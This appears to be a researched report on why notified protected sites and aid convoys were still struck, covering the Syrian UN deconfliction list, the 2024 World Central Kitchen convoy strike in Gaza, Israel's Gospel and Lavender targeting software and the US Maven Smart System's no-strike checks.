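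Misuse is a stronger accusation than disregard because it means that the list helped an attacker find or select a hospital. Lowcock hinted at misuse in May 2019, when he observed that many listed sites that were not hospitals had escaped attack. That suggests someone was singling out hospitals, but not that they needed the list to find them. SAMS counted 22 medical facilities attacked in the first weeks of the offensive, nine of them on the list, while the Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 24, with six on the list. These counts can't show whether listing raised the risk without the share of all the area's facilities that were listed. If 40 percent were listed, an attacker who ignored the list would be expected to hit about nine listed facilities out of 22. If 10 percent were listed, the expected number would be about two, and nine would be alarming.

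These failures need different remedies. Sending the information to more recipients and requiring them to acknowledge it would help when it does not arrive, and most of the Board's recommendations were of this kind. Such measures do not help when a recipient ignores the information or uses it to find hospitals. Encryption does not help either, because that recipient is authorised to read the information.

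### The dispute over sharing coordinates

Organisations had reasons to share coordinates even if they did not trust Russia or Syria. The twelve that joined in April 2018 said they expected attacks to continue, but hoped that notification would deter some and improve the reporting of the rest. OCHA had assured them that it would monitor and report alleged attacks. The Century Foundation adds that a government that has received a hospital's coordinates can hardly claim to have bombed it by mistake.

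For years, doctors resisted sharing their facilities' locations. David Lillie, the director of SAMS, told the UN Security Council that field staff feared local people would blame them if a strike followed. They agreed to share after an offensive in eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, hit 13 health facilities within 48 hours, because they concluded that attackers would target them either way. Days after they shared the locations, a bunker-busting bomb hit a hospital in Arbin. Lillie also said that a third of the facilities hit by air strikes dated from before the war, so their locations were already public.

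Coordinates reveal far more about a hospital in a cave or reinforced basement than about one that has stood on the same street for thirty years. Many hospitals in rebel areas had moved into such places and stopped displaying the red crescent, which made sharing their locations riskier. Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016, refused to share its location and believes that is why it survived, though one hospital's survival is weak evidence. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, he also refused because a UN representative would not promise to blame Russia if the hospital was bombed after he shared its location.

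The record was useful only if someone acted on it, and by June 2019, Lillie said, nobody had completed an investigation of any attack on the facilities notified the year before. The 2024 complaint shows that the record can still help to build a case, though five years is a long time for a deterrent to take effect. Health workers interviewed for *The cascading impacts of attacks on health in Syria* described a deep mistrust of the UN, and one physician told the researchers, "We did everything we had to do."

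The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre argues that the UN should have stopped sharing coordinates once Syria declared that Idlib's hospitals were no longer civilian. OCHA kept the system running for organisations that asked for it, although Lowcock said he was not sure that it protected anyone. Letting each agency choose who received its coordinates was a reasonable compromise, but it did little to protect agencies in Idlib. Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that only Russia and Syria flew aircraft where the strikes were happening. An agency that kept its coordinates secret from both governments therefore gave up any chance of preventing an accidental air strike.

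### Russia's objections and withdrawal

In July 2019, Nebenzia told reporters that Russia's defence ministry had found no attack at nine of eleven facilities reported hit, and that Russian forces had not damaged the other two, according to Gulf News' *End Syria hospital attacks, Russia told at UN*. In September he showed before-and-after photographs of apparently intact buildings. He also warned that fighters might put a building on the list and then shelter in it, according to TASS's *Russia’s UN envoy demonstrates photos to prove Idlib hospitals not damaged*.

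Aerial photographs published to deny a strike need checking. Human Rights Watch found that after a strike killed 43 civilians at a market in Maarat al-Numan on 22 July 2019, the Russian military denied the attack and published aerial images of a different market 350 metres away.

Russia left the mechanism on 23 June 2020, less than three months after the Board's summary appeared. Its foreign ministry called the scheme a unilateral OCHA initiative with no basis in law or in any Security Council resolution, according to TASS's *UN humanitarian affairs office should discuss deconfliction directly with Syria*. The ministry also objected that OCHA had bypassed the Syrian government and that the UN could not tell whether a listed building was still a hospital because it had no access to Idlib. Nebenzia said Russian checks had repeatedly found terrorist headquarters at listed sites.

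Some of this criticism was fair. The Board itself had criticised the exclusion of Damascus, and OCHA did not verify the information it forwarded. But flaws in the list did not remove the hospitals' legal protection. According to The Century Foundation, as of June 2019 neither Russia nor Syria had offered evidence that fighters were misusing medical sites or that anyone had given the required warnings before attacks.

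*Russia Quits UN System Aimed at Protecting Hospitals, Aid in Syria* (The Algemeiner, 2020) reported that the UN replied that the law bound every party, whether or not it took part in the system. After leaving, Russia could more easily claim not to know about clinics that opened later, but it still had the coordinates that OCHA had already sent.

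## Gaza, April 2024: the World Central Kitchen convoy

In Syria, it often remained unclear whether the attackers had received the coordinates, but in Gaza the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) had given the Israeli authorities details of its route and vehicles, along with photographs of its staff. The authorities had approved the plan. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three WCK vehicles within four minutes and killed all seven people inside: an Australian, an American-Canadian, a Pole, a Palestinian and three British security staff.

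The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) took responsibility and published brief findings on 5 April in *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024). The most detailed account is the Australian foreign ministry's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), written by Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin. Binskin could not compel anyone to give evidence, but he questioned the Israeli investigators and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video. It had no sound, so he could not hear what the operators and their officers were telling one another. In August 2026 Israeli military prosecutors closed the case, and the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents Examined by the General Staff* (2026) differs from Binskin's account on several points.

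### Who had the plan

WCK sent its request to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), the section of Israel's defence ministry that handles daily aid movements in Gaza. The request followed an agreed template and listed the task, the route, the specific vehicles and the staff, with photographs. The CLA translated it and passed the approved version to Southern Command, the headquarters for operations in Gaza. The CLA regarded WCK as a model for other aid groups, so careless paperwork by the charity does not explain what followed.

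Southern Command had an operations order for the delivery, WCK's second shipment of food by sea. According to Binskin, the order dealt mainly with the jetty where the trucks would load. A separate annex, which Southern Command circulated several hours later, covered the journeys to and from the jetty. An officer who read only the order would not have known about the cars.

Binskin's report and Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza*, an Israeli news report on the military's investigation, together give this picture of who knew what:

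| Level | What it had |
|---|---|
| CLA | The full request, with route, vehicles and staff |
| Southern Command | The order and, hours later, the annex |
| 162nd Division | Instructions that aid convoys include marked pickups as well as trucks |
| Nahal Brigade's attack cell, which directed the strikes | A belief that the convoy consisted only of trucks |
| Drone operators | Live video, without the details of the plan |

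Accounts differ on why the details in the annex did not reach the drone operator. The Israeli investigators told Binskin that the higher levels of Southern Command had not passed them down to the brigade and the operator. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel dismisses two officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024) reports that the military also said officers had failed to read messages saying the workers would leave the warehouse in cars, and that it could not say exactly where communication had broken down. Binskin allows for both explanations, which call for different remedies. A brigade that never receives the annex needs to be on the distribution list, while officers who receive it but don't open it need the three vehicles to appear on the screen they already watch.

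### How the brigade took the vehicles for Hamas

The trucks finished loading at about 20:30, but the convoy had to wait for permission to leave, partly because WCK had trouble communicating with the CLA. Two drones had been watching another aid convoy about four kilometres to the east. They reached the WCK convoy only after it had left the jetty, so their operators had not seen the escort vehicles set off with the trucks.

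At a WCK centre on the way, guards from a local contractor climbed onto the trucks. WCK policy prohibited guards from carrying weapons, but one of them fired into the air from the top of a trailer. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. When the trucks reached the warehouse in Deir al-Balah, the operators saw 15 to 20 people around the escort vehicles, including two to four gunmen. The brigade asked for permission to strike the vehicles. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid trucks, and the division commander banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

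The guards then drove north in their own vehicle. A drone followed it for three minutes to another warehouse, where up to four gunmen got out. The brigade gave up on targeting them because they would be inside before it could strike. The three WCK vehicles drove west towards the coast. A drone operator believed that one of the drivers had put a gun into a vehicle, and the brigade attacked these three instead, killing seven unarmed people. The object was probably a bag, military officials said in a briefing covered by Michigan Public's *Israel's military dismisses officers over World Central Kitchen airstrike* (2024).

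Ynet reports that brigade staff thought the division commander's order had lapsed because the humanitarian mission ended when the trucks entered the warehouse. The vehicles were in a zone where any strike needed the division commander's approval, so the staff should still have asked for it before firing, but they did not. No Israeli troops were nearby, so nobody could claim self-defence as the Americans had at Kunduz.

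After the first missile, two survivors ran to the second vehicle, and after the second missile, two survivors ran to the third. The military's rules required the attack cell to identify each vehicle afresh before firing on it, but the cell did not. Binskin estimates that one person died in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third. Nobody in the cell had seen the plan, but following that rule might still have saved six people.

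Binskin concluded that the IDF had not knowingly attacked WCK, and that confirmation bias probably made the misidentification worse. The investigators told him that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone video alone, and no published account attributes the choice of target to Israel's AI-assisted tools. World Central Kitchen (2026) insists that the IDF "knew our team’s movements, identities and activities in advance". The CLA and Southern Command did know, but nobody has published evidence that the attack cell did. The question is still worth pressing because British media reported that a senior brigade officer involved in the strikes had signed a letter in January 2024 calling for limits on aid to Gaza. Binskin left that matter to the military's chief lawyer, and the IDF did not address it when it closed the case. Recordings of the cell members' conversations, if they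 exist, would be the best evidence of whether they knew.

### Roof markings and telephone calls

World Central Kitchen's *7 WCK team members killed in Gaza* (2024) describes the vehicles as two armoured cars with the charity's logo and one soft-skinned vehicle. The logos on the roofs were stickers, and the military says the drone operators could not see them in the dark. According to The Jerusalem Post, the operators were using thermal imaging. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a printed logo at the same temperature as the roof around it almost disappears. (Ynet blames a lack of thermal imaging, which is hard to square with operators who could watch people carrying bags at that hour.)

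WCK says that the military had "full visual clarity" on clearly marked vehicles. Binskin found that the operators' video was sharper than the grainy clip the IDF had shown diplomats, but he accepted that the markings were not visible at night. The type of vehicle also misled the operators. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military associated Toyota pickups with Hamas and did not expect aid workers to use them.

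The attack cell contacted the CLA about armed men while the convoy was still driving to the warehouse. The CLA tried to reach the convoy, then WCK's international contacts, and finally reached the charity's headquarters in the United States. After several attempts, headquarters exchanged WhatsApp messages with a staff member who had gone ahead to the warehouse and who said the guards had "fake guns". Headquarters told the CLA that it would deal with the guns once the job was done. The exchange seems to have continued after the missiles hit, because the CLA did not know about the strikes.

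The missiles were about two minutes apart, so a query relayed from Gaza to the United States and back could not have stopped the second or third. The cell also had no reason to call between strikes, since it believed it was hitting Hamas. In its 2026 account, the IDF says its personnel tried for about half an hour to reach WCK to check who was in the vehicles, but failed. But the CLA already had a list of WCK's vehicles and staff, so it could have told the cell, if asked, whether WCK was using three white escort vehicles that night.

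IDF personnel told Binskin that they learned of the mistake from social media, about an hour later.

### Why a convoy is harder to record than a building

Unlike the record of a hospital, which stays correct until the hospital moves, the record of a convoy has to be right about both place and time. A convoy that drives at 20 kilometres an hour and leaves 30 minutes late will be 10 kilometres behind its planned position. The military can allow for delays by protecting the whole route for several hours, but that would also protect every other vehicle on the road, which commanders are unlikely to accept.

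The WCK convoy also departed from its plan twice. It did not take the agreed route to the warehouse, and afterwards, because it was late, the staff headed straight for their accommodation in Rafah instead of returning to the WCK centre. Binskin found that neither change played a part in the attack, because investigators noticed the first only later and the brigade had decided to fire before the vehicles turned south. In 2026 the IDF nevertheless listed the departure from the agreed route among the reasons for the mistake, although officers who did not have the plan could hardly have noticed a departure from it. But even a better system would have stopped protecting the three vehicles when they turned towards Rafah if it protected only vehicles on the planned route.

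Vehicles are also hard to identify from above. Staff photographs can help a soldier at a checkpoint but not a drone operator looking at a white roof. Convoys split up and passengers change vehicles. A GPS tracker in each car would solve much of this if its signal reached the people watching the drone video. Binskin suggested making aid groups' live positions available to the IDF, but acknowledged that this would require a high degree of trust.

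A notification can also arrive too late to reach the troops on the road. On 18 November 2023, an MSF convoy of five vehicles tried to leave Gaza City on a route it had coordinated with the military. The IDF says final approval came shortly before the convoy left and the soldiers at the checkpoint did not know about it. The convoy waited for hours and then turned back, and other soldiers saw vehicles driving against the permitted direction. Two people died. MSF told Human Rights Watch (2024) that the army had attacked the convoy and that staff had kept the CLA informed throughout the return. The IDF says its troops fired only warning shots, which may have ricocheted, and that the return was uncoordinated. If both are right about the contacts, the soldiers in the convoy's path did not know where it was even though the CLA did.

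Ambulances have even less time. In January 2024 the Palestine Red Crescent coordinated an ambulance's movement, then sent it to rescue Hind Rajab, a child trapped in a car that Israeli troops had fired on. A shell allegedly hit the ambulance when it arrived and killed both paramedics. *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026) reports that military prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in August 2026 because of apparent failures in that coordination.

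### Reforms and the closing of the case

Within days of the WCK strikes, the chief of the general staff dismissed the major and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command. The military also promised stickers that drones could see at night. It told Binskin about three further changes: a revised order on who approves strikes, briefings in which senior officers told troops to follow the rules, and a Joint Coordination Cell that brought together the CLA and Southern Command and that aid groups could attend.

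Of the three, the military described only the coordination cell in enough detail for Binskin to assess. The cell was still at an early stage when he visited in May 2024. It held daily and weekly meetings and did not direct operations. It might get a convoy plan to the right brigade the day before, but it could not tell a drone operator at 23:09 whose cars were on the screen. The revised approval order may matter more, depending on what it requires. WCK's security contractor said coordination with the CLA had improved. WCK resumed work at the end of April 2024 and, Human Rights Watch reports, said it had received "no concrete assurances" that the military's procedures had changed.

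There is little later evidence on whether the changes worked, and the best-documented case is discouraging. On 23 March 2025, soldiers waiting in ambush in Tel al-Sultan, in Rafah, fired on a fire truck, several ambulances and a UN vehicle, killing 15 people. As at Deir al-Balah, they took a vehicle for Hamas and then fired on others that arrived later. The IDF's own inquiry concluded that the troops had made professional errors, disobeyed orders and not reported everything that happened, according to Common Dreams' *'Another Day, Another Cover-Up,' Rights Group Says as IDF Releases Report* (2025). Military prosecutors have since opened a criminal investigation. The IDF's account does not mention any advance coordination of these vehicles, so the case is a poor test of the coordination cell but a better one of the briefings, which were supposed to make troops follow the rules.

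Prosecutors took more than two years to decide the WCK case. In August 2026 they found "serious failures" but no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The chief military prosecutor made the decision because the military's chief lawyer knew someone involved. Binskin had wanted Israel to publish its reasons, but those it gave are less informative than the findings of 2024. The IDF said that WCK had hired armed guards because the convoy was running late, whereas Binskin thought it might never be possible to establish how the guards came to be armed. The IDF left out the annex, the division commander's order and the rule that the attack cell broke. It also called the dismissed major the brigade's "Humanitarian Assistance Officer", though in 2024 it had called the same officer the fire support commander, a very different job.

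Britain, Australia and Canada criticised the decision, as reported in The Irish Times' *UK, Australia and Canada criticise Israel over Gaza aid convoy killings decision* (2026). Poland summoned the Israeli ambassador and pointed to its own prosecutors' parallel investigation, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026). The IDF says it has completed reviews of about 150 incidents in the war, but its August statement covered only five. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* notes that the statement omitted many others that Israel had promised to investigate, including strikes on a hospital that killed five journalists in August 2025. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell whether convoy plans now reach the brigades.

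### Strikes on other notified sites

Six weeks after the attack on the WCK convoy, Human Rights Watch reported that it was one of at least eight Israeli strikes since October 2023 on convoys or premises whose locations aid agencies had shared. These strikes killed at least 15 people, and none of the agencies received a warning. The researchers met staff from 11 aid organisations and UN agencies in Egypt, checked photographs, videos and satellite images, and read a UN inspection report on one bombed guest house. They also drew on a *New York Times* investigation of five of the cases. Israel did not answer their letter, but it had commented on most of the cases elsewhere. The seven besides WCK were:

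| Date | Site | Killed | Israel's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2023 | MSF convoy, Gaza City | 2 | In 2026: warning shots at an uncoordinated convoy, with a possible ricochet |
| 9 December 2023 | Guest house of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, Rafah | 0 | A senior officer told UNRWA it was an error |
| 8 January 2024 | MSF shelter, Khan Yunis | 1 | Denied it to the *New York Times*; told MSF the damage was collateral |
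| 18 January 2024 | Guest house of two aid groups, near Khan Yunis | 0 | Six different explanations, according to the groups |
| 5 February 2024 | UNRWA convoy, Nuseirat | 0 | Acknowledged it and promised preventive measures, according to UNRWA |
| 20 February 2024 | MSF guest house, Khan Yunis | 2 | In 2024: a building with "terror activity"; in 2026: troops lacked current information that it was MSF's |
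| 8 March 2024 | Home of an employee of the aid group Anera, al-Zuwaida | 3 | The target was a Hamas member |

Human Rights Watch looked for notified sites that Israel had attacked, so its cases cannot show how often notification fails. Ynet reported that the military said it had coordinated safely with aid groups 6,000 times by April 2024. If most of those were convoy movements, the three convoy attacks in the study amount to about one for every 2,000 movements. At that rate, an agency with five movements a day would expect an attack roughly every 400 days. The real rate is probably higher, because the researchers counted only the attacks they could document.

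The cases are more useful for showing where notifications got lost. UNRWA had re-sent the coordinates of its Rafah guest house on the day the Israeli navy fired at it. Two months later, naval gunfire hit an UNRWA truck in a convoy that had stopped at an agreed holding point and reported its arrival. Notifications may have reached the liaison office but not the ships, although Israel has not confirmed this.

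The shelling of the MSF guest house on 20 February is the clearest failure to deliver deconfliction information. MSF says the Israeli authorities confirmed after the attack that they had received the building's coordinates. In 2026 the IDF said its troops had not known the building was MSF's and that the sign was on the side facing away from them. It said they had fired a single shell at a dark window overlooking their route and had seen no movement in the building. This account fits poorly with the military's 2024 claim that it had identified "terror activity" there. In its *Statement on Israeli Military's decision to deny a criminal investigation* (2026), MSF condemned the closing of this case and the convoy case, nearly two years after it had asked for a review.

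The Anera case is different because Israel says it hit the target it intended. Anera had e-mailed the coordinates and photographs of the house where its logistics coordinator, Mousa Shawwa, was living with his family, and the Israeli authorities replied that their "system" was processing the location. The bomb killed Shawwa, his brother-in-law and his six-year-old son. Israel told the *New York Times* that it had aimed at a Hamas member who took part in the 7 October 2023 attack, but Anera says nobody has told it who that was. If Israel's explanation is true, the military was looking for a person, and the record of the house could have helped only if someone had checked the address before the strike.

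## Israel's Gospel and Lavender: targets indexed by building and by person

Israel says that when it bombed the house Anera had notified it about, it was targeting a particular man. The Israeli military uses software to help find both buildings and people, and a list of protected places works much less well against the software that finds people. Most of the public detail comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers anonymously. The military disputes much of what the officers said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

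### Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, points analysts to buildings that might be military targets. According to RUSI, its reported inputs are drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and the movements of individuals and large groups. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the output includes automatic recommendations to attack homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. One former officer said a person looks at each target before the attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

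The sources also said each target file gives the number of civilians an attack on the home is likely to kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer likely civilian deaths. +972 Magazine reports no error rate for Gospel.

The best-documented effect is faster target production. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that the system generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the military had at times produced 50 a year. The military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, but nobody has said how many of those came from Gospel.

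A building has coordinates from the moment Gospel proposes it, so software could then compare it with a no-strike list. But one source said the military sometimes shelled on the basis of "wide cellular pinpointing", a rough phone location, because getting a better one would have taken more work. The area covered by such a rough location can contain a clinic even if the point at its centre is an ordinary house.

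### Lavender

Lavender deals with people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war. By their account, the software analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It learns which features known militants share and looks for them in everyone else.

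A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The war had displaced 1.7 million people within weeks, so many civilians would have shown the last of these features.

Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target. A senior officer, B., said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, and that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved the use of its lists without requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. For supposed junior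 militants, the remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each, which was enough to hear whether the voice was male.

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this only roughly estimates how many were wrongly marked. The sample tested the list at one setting, and the officers said a looser setting brought in police and civil defence workers. It also checked whether people belonged to Hamas, not whether they still carried the phone the military was following. According to B., most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

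One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If so, the model learned to treat the calling patterns of rescue crews as suspicious. The officers said Lavender also flagged people using devices that had once belonged to a militant, so an aid worker who bought a second-hand phone could have been marked. The no-strike entry for that worker's clinic would not have corrected the mistake.

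### "Where's Daddy?"

A strike requires a location as well as a name and a score. The officers told +972 Magazine that surveillance systems automatically linked people to their family homes, and that several tracking programs followed thousands of them at once. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered the house, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. One source had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. On several occasions, the army bombed a house without the target inside because nobody had verified his location in real time.

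The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of them, E., said it took place only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the account that the army approved the lists after about two weeks. The sources agreed that by April 2024 the military had stopped producing such targets in bulk. One reason was that most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had moved, so the databases that linked people to houses were no longer much use.

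### The military's account

The military told +972 Magazine in 2024 that no such kill list existed and that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a longer answer published that June and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls the claim that AI autonomously selects targets "completely false". It says an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander assesses the expected civilian harm of that particular attack before deciding whether to strike. It says Gospel suggests objects for the analyst to research. It describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about people, and says being in it is not enough to make someone a target. The IDF gives no error rate, review time or number of people.

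Part of the conflict arises because the IDF is describing its rules, while the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war. A rule can require an independent examination without specifying how long it must take. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024) that critics take the 20 seconds out of context, because other checks follow. He has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tools, but B., one of the officers, partly supports him, saying that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. Other officers said that this examination had become a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says its procedures do not permit strikes by category.

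The officers' account of Lavender has more support than the claim that it only organises data. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems later told the *Washington Post* that Lavender gives each person a score. The evidence for 20-second reviews is much weaker because it comes from a handful of anonymous officers who may not have been typical.

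### What later reporting changed

The *Washington Post* investigation also made the distinction between the two tools less clear. It described Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from several algorithms, and it dated Lavender to 2020, although +972 Magazine had said the military developed Lavender for the current war. Sylvia (2025) still separates Gospel for fixed targets from Lavender for people. But if a person's score can feed a recommendation to bomb a house, what looks like a building target may depend on an old guess about who lives there.

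The IDF told the *Washington Post* that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, according to the *NZ Herald*. Neither the IDF nor the official gave data to support these statements.

Reporting from 2026 focuses more on what happens after someone has chosen a target. Ynet News' *Seconds that save lives* describes the software behind Israel's operations in Iran and Lebanon that year. Loham links the bank of targets to available aircraft and munitions, and turns a plan into a mission that reaches the pilot. Maestro gives headquarters, the air force and regional commands the same picture of the battlefield. Gantt-IT manages timing and sends Maestro data so that, for example, an air strike does not hit a place while Israeli troops are there. Ynet News reports a pace of more than 15,000 targets in 15 days,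 over twice the rate in Gaza in autumn 2023.

### Where aid data might enter

Neither the officers nor the IDF mentions aid notifications or a list of protected sites as an input to Gospel, Lavender or "Where's Daddy?", or as a filter on what the tools propose. The IDF lists satellite images, intercepts, human sources, sensors, captured documents and open sources. It says that commanders weigh "humanitarian" considerations, but doesn't say where they get the information to do so.

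*IDF’s Gaza maps now show sensitive sites*, a Jerusalem Post article from well before the current war, reports that new army maps marked more than 3,000 sites as off limits, including hospitals, schools, UN facilities, flour mills and food stores. The Gaza liaison office compiled the list of sites, mostly from information provided by aid organisations and the Palestinian Authority, and military intelligence reviewed each one. This covers the first two links, sending and recording. It is not publicly known whether the list still exists in that form or whether any targeting software reads it.

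There is some evidence of a later check. The Algemeiner's *The IDF's Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (2023), a sympathetic commentary, says that strikes close to hospitals, schools or mosques need approval from the area commander and sometimes from the chief of staff. This rule works only if someone knows where those sites are, which implies a list or a map. The commentary doesn't mention aid warehouses, guest houses or convoys. Schmitt thinks the IDF's procedures probably require extra verification for sensitive targets, but he is presuming this from his experience elsewhere. Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), by a US Army lawyer whom the IDF invited to study its methods in 2015, reports that military lawyers review each target planners propose for proportionality problems. It doesn't describe a list of protected sites.

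Ben Kimon's *IDF* reports that defence officials said they dropped hundreds of targets during approval because of proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. So the later stages stop some strikes, but the officials did not say whether an aid notification had ever stopped one. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* records that the organisation sent the military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 and got no reply.

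Schmitt argues that Gospel and Lavender help the military meet its duty to verify targets because they put all the available information in front of the analyst. But the systems can show only the information they contain. If humanitarian notifications never reach the analyst, as the World Central Kitchen plan never reached the drone operators, the analyst sees more reasons to suspect a building without seeing the information that could protect it.

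### A person has no fixed coordinates

Software can check a target against a no-strike list only if the target has coordinates. A person listed as a target has a name, a phone number and perhaps a home address, but the strike location is not known until someone locates him.

In a hypothetical case, officers approve a man as a target at 09:00 on Monday. His file gives a home address two kilometres from the nearest site on the no-strike list, so the software records that the target passed the check. On Wednesday he moves his family into a cousin's flat, 60 metres from a clinic whose location an aid agency had submitted for deconfliction a month earlier. At 22:40 on Thursday, his phone appears at the flat and the targeting officer receives an alert. The file still shows Monday's pass when a commander approves the strike at 22:50, and the aircraft drops its bomb at 23:05.

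The agency sent the right coordinates, the military recorded them, and the software worked correctly on Monday, but it compared the clinic with a house where the man no longer lived. Someone needed to repeat the check at 22:40, when the target got a new location, and again just before 23:05, because he could have walked to the clinic in those 25 minutes.

The US practice of comparing the no-strike and target lists whenever one of them changes would miss this, because neither list changes when the man moves. A separate US rule requires staff to check every target immediately before an attack, and that check would catch it if they use the coordinates of the flat.

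Files with no address are more dangerous. Searching the no-strike list for a target without coordinates returns nothing, and a badly designed program would display that result the same way as a search that found no listed site nearby. The program should display "not checked" until the file has a location.

Human Rights Watch (2024) questions whether phone locations are accurate enough for strikes. Suppose a phone's position is accurate to within 150 metres and the alarm sounds for any protected site within 100 metres of that position. A clinic 120 metres away would not set off the alarm, although the targeted man could be inside it. To be safe, the software would have to add the two distances and sound the alarm at 250 metres.

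In Gaza that would be close to useless. The strip covers about 365 square kilometres. If 3,000 protected sites were placed at random, circles of 100 metres around them would cover about 23 percent of the land, and circles of 250 metres about 80 percent. Officers who saw an alarm on four targets out of five would soon ignore the alarms. The list is therefore useful against this kind of target only if a drone or another source confirms a precise location before the strike.

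Computing power is not the obstacle. If the military tracked 37,000 people and each moved twice a day, comparing every new location with 3,000 sites would take 222 million distance calculations a day, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Agencies could give the military details of their staff as well as their locations. World Central Kitchen had already sent photographs of its staff. Names and phone numbers could allow software to recognise aid workers wherever they slept, but would also allow the military to track them, and few agencies would hand over such data to a force they did not trust.

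Repeating the check is probably practical, since the Israeli military already uses Gantt-IT and Maestro to help it avoid bombing a place while its own soldiers are there. Soldiers move too, so checking for them requires their positions at the time of the strike. A notified clinic is easier to include because it doesn't move.

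## The Maven Smart System: how software checks a target against the no-strike list

The Maven Smart System is the main US targeting platform. Palantir, which builds it, has described how the software looks for protected places near a proposed target. The Israeli military has not said whether its own targeting tools read a list of protected sites.

### From sensor data to a ranked target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. "Maven" now covers many programs, including software that recognises objects in images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff see the results and act on them.

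The platform gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, accounting for time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026).

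Proposed targets also need approval. Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a board on which staff move each target from identification to execution and then to damage assessment. Authorised users decide which approvals a sensitive target needs, and the software logs every change. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of this process can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the system does the rest.

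Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that before Maven the same work took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. A warning could be lost in any of those transfers. A shared platform reduces that risk, but an error in its data reaches everyone who uses it.

### Language models and the system's official status

Anthropic's language model, Claude, powered the platform's language functions during the Iran war. CSIS says such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, search uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

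Accounts differ on how much Claude influenced target selection. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) disputes a common description of Claude's role, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the school in Minab that US forces hit. The no-strike check doesn't need a language model because it only has to calculate distances.

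Before the war, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use". In early March, while US forces were reportedly still using the model in Iran, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which obliged military suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of these models would be available in Maven. According to *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026), the Pentagon confirmed in June 2026 that another model, Grok, had supported targeting in the Iran strikes.

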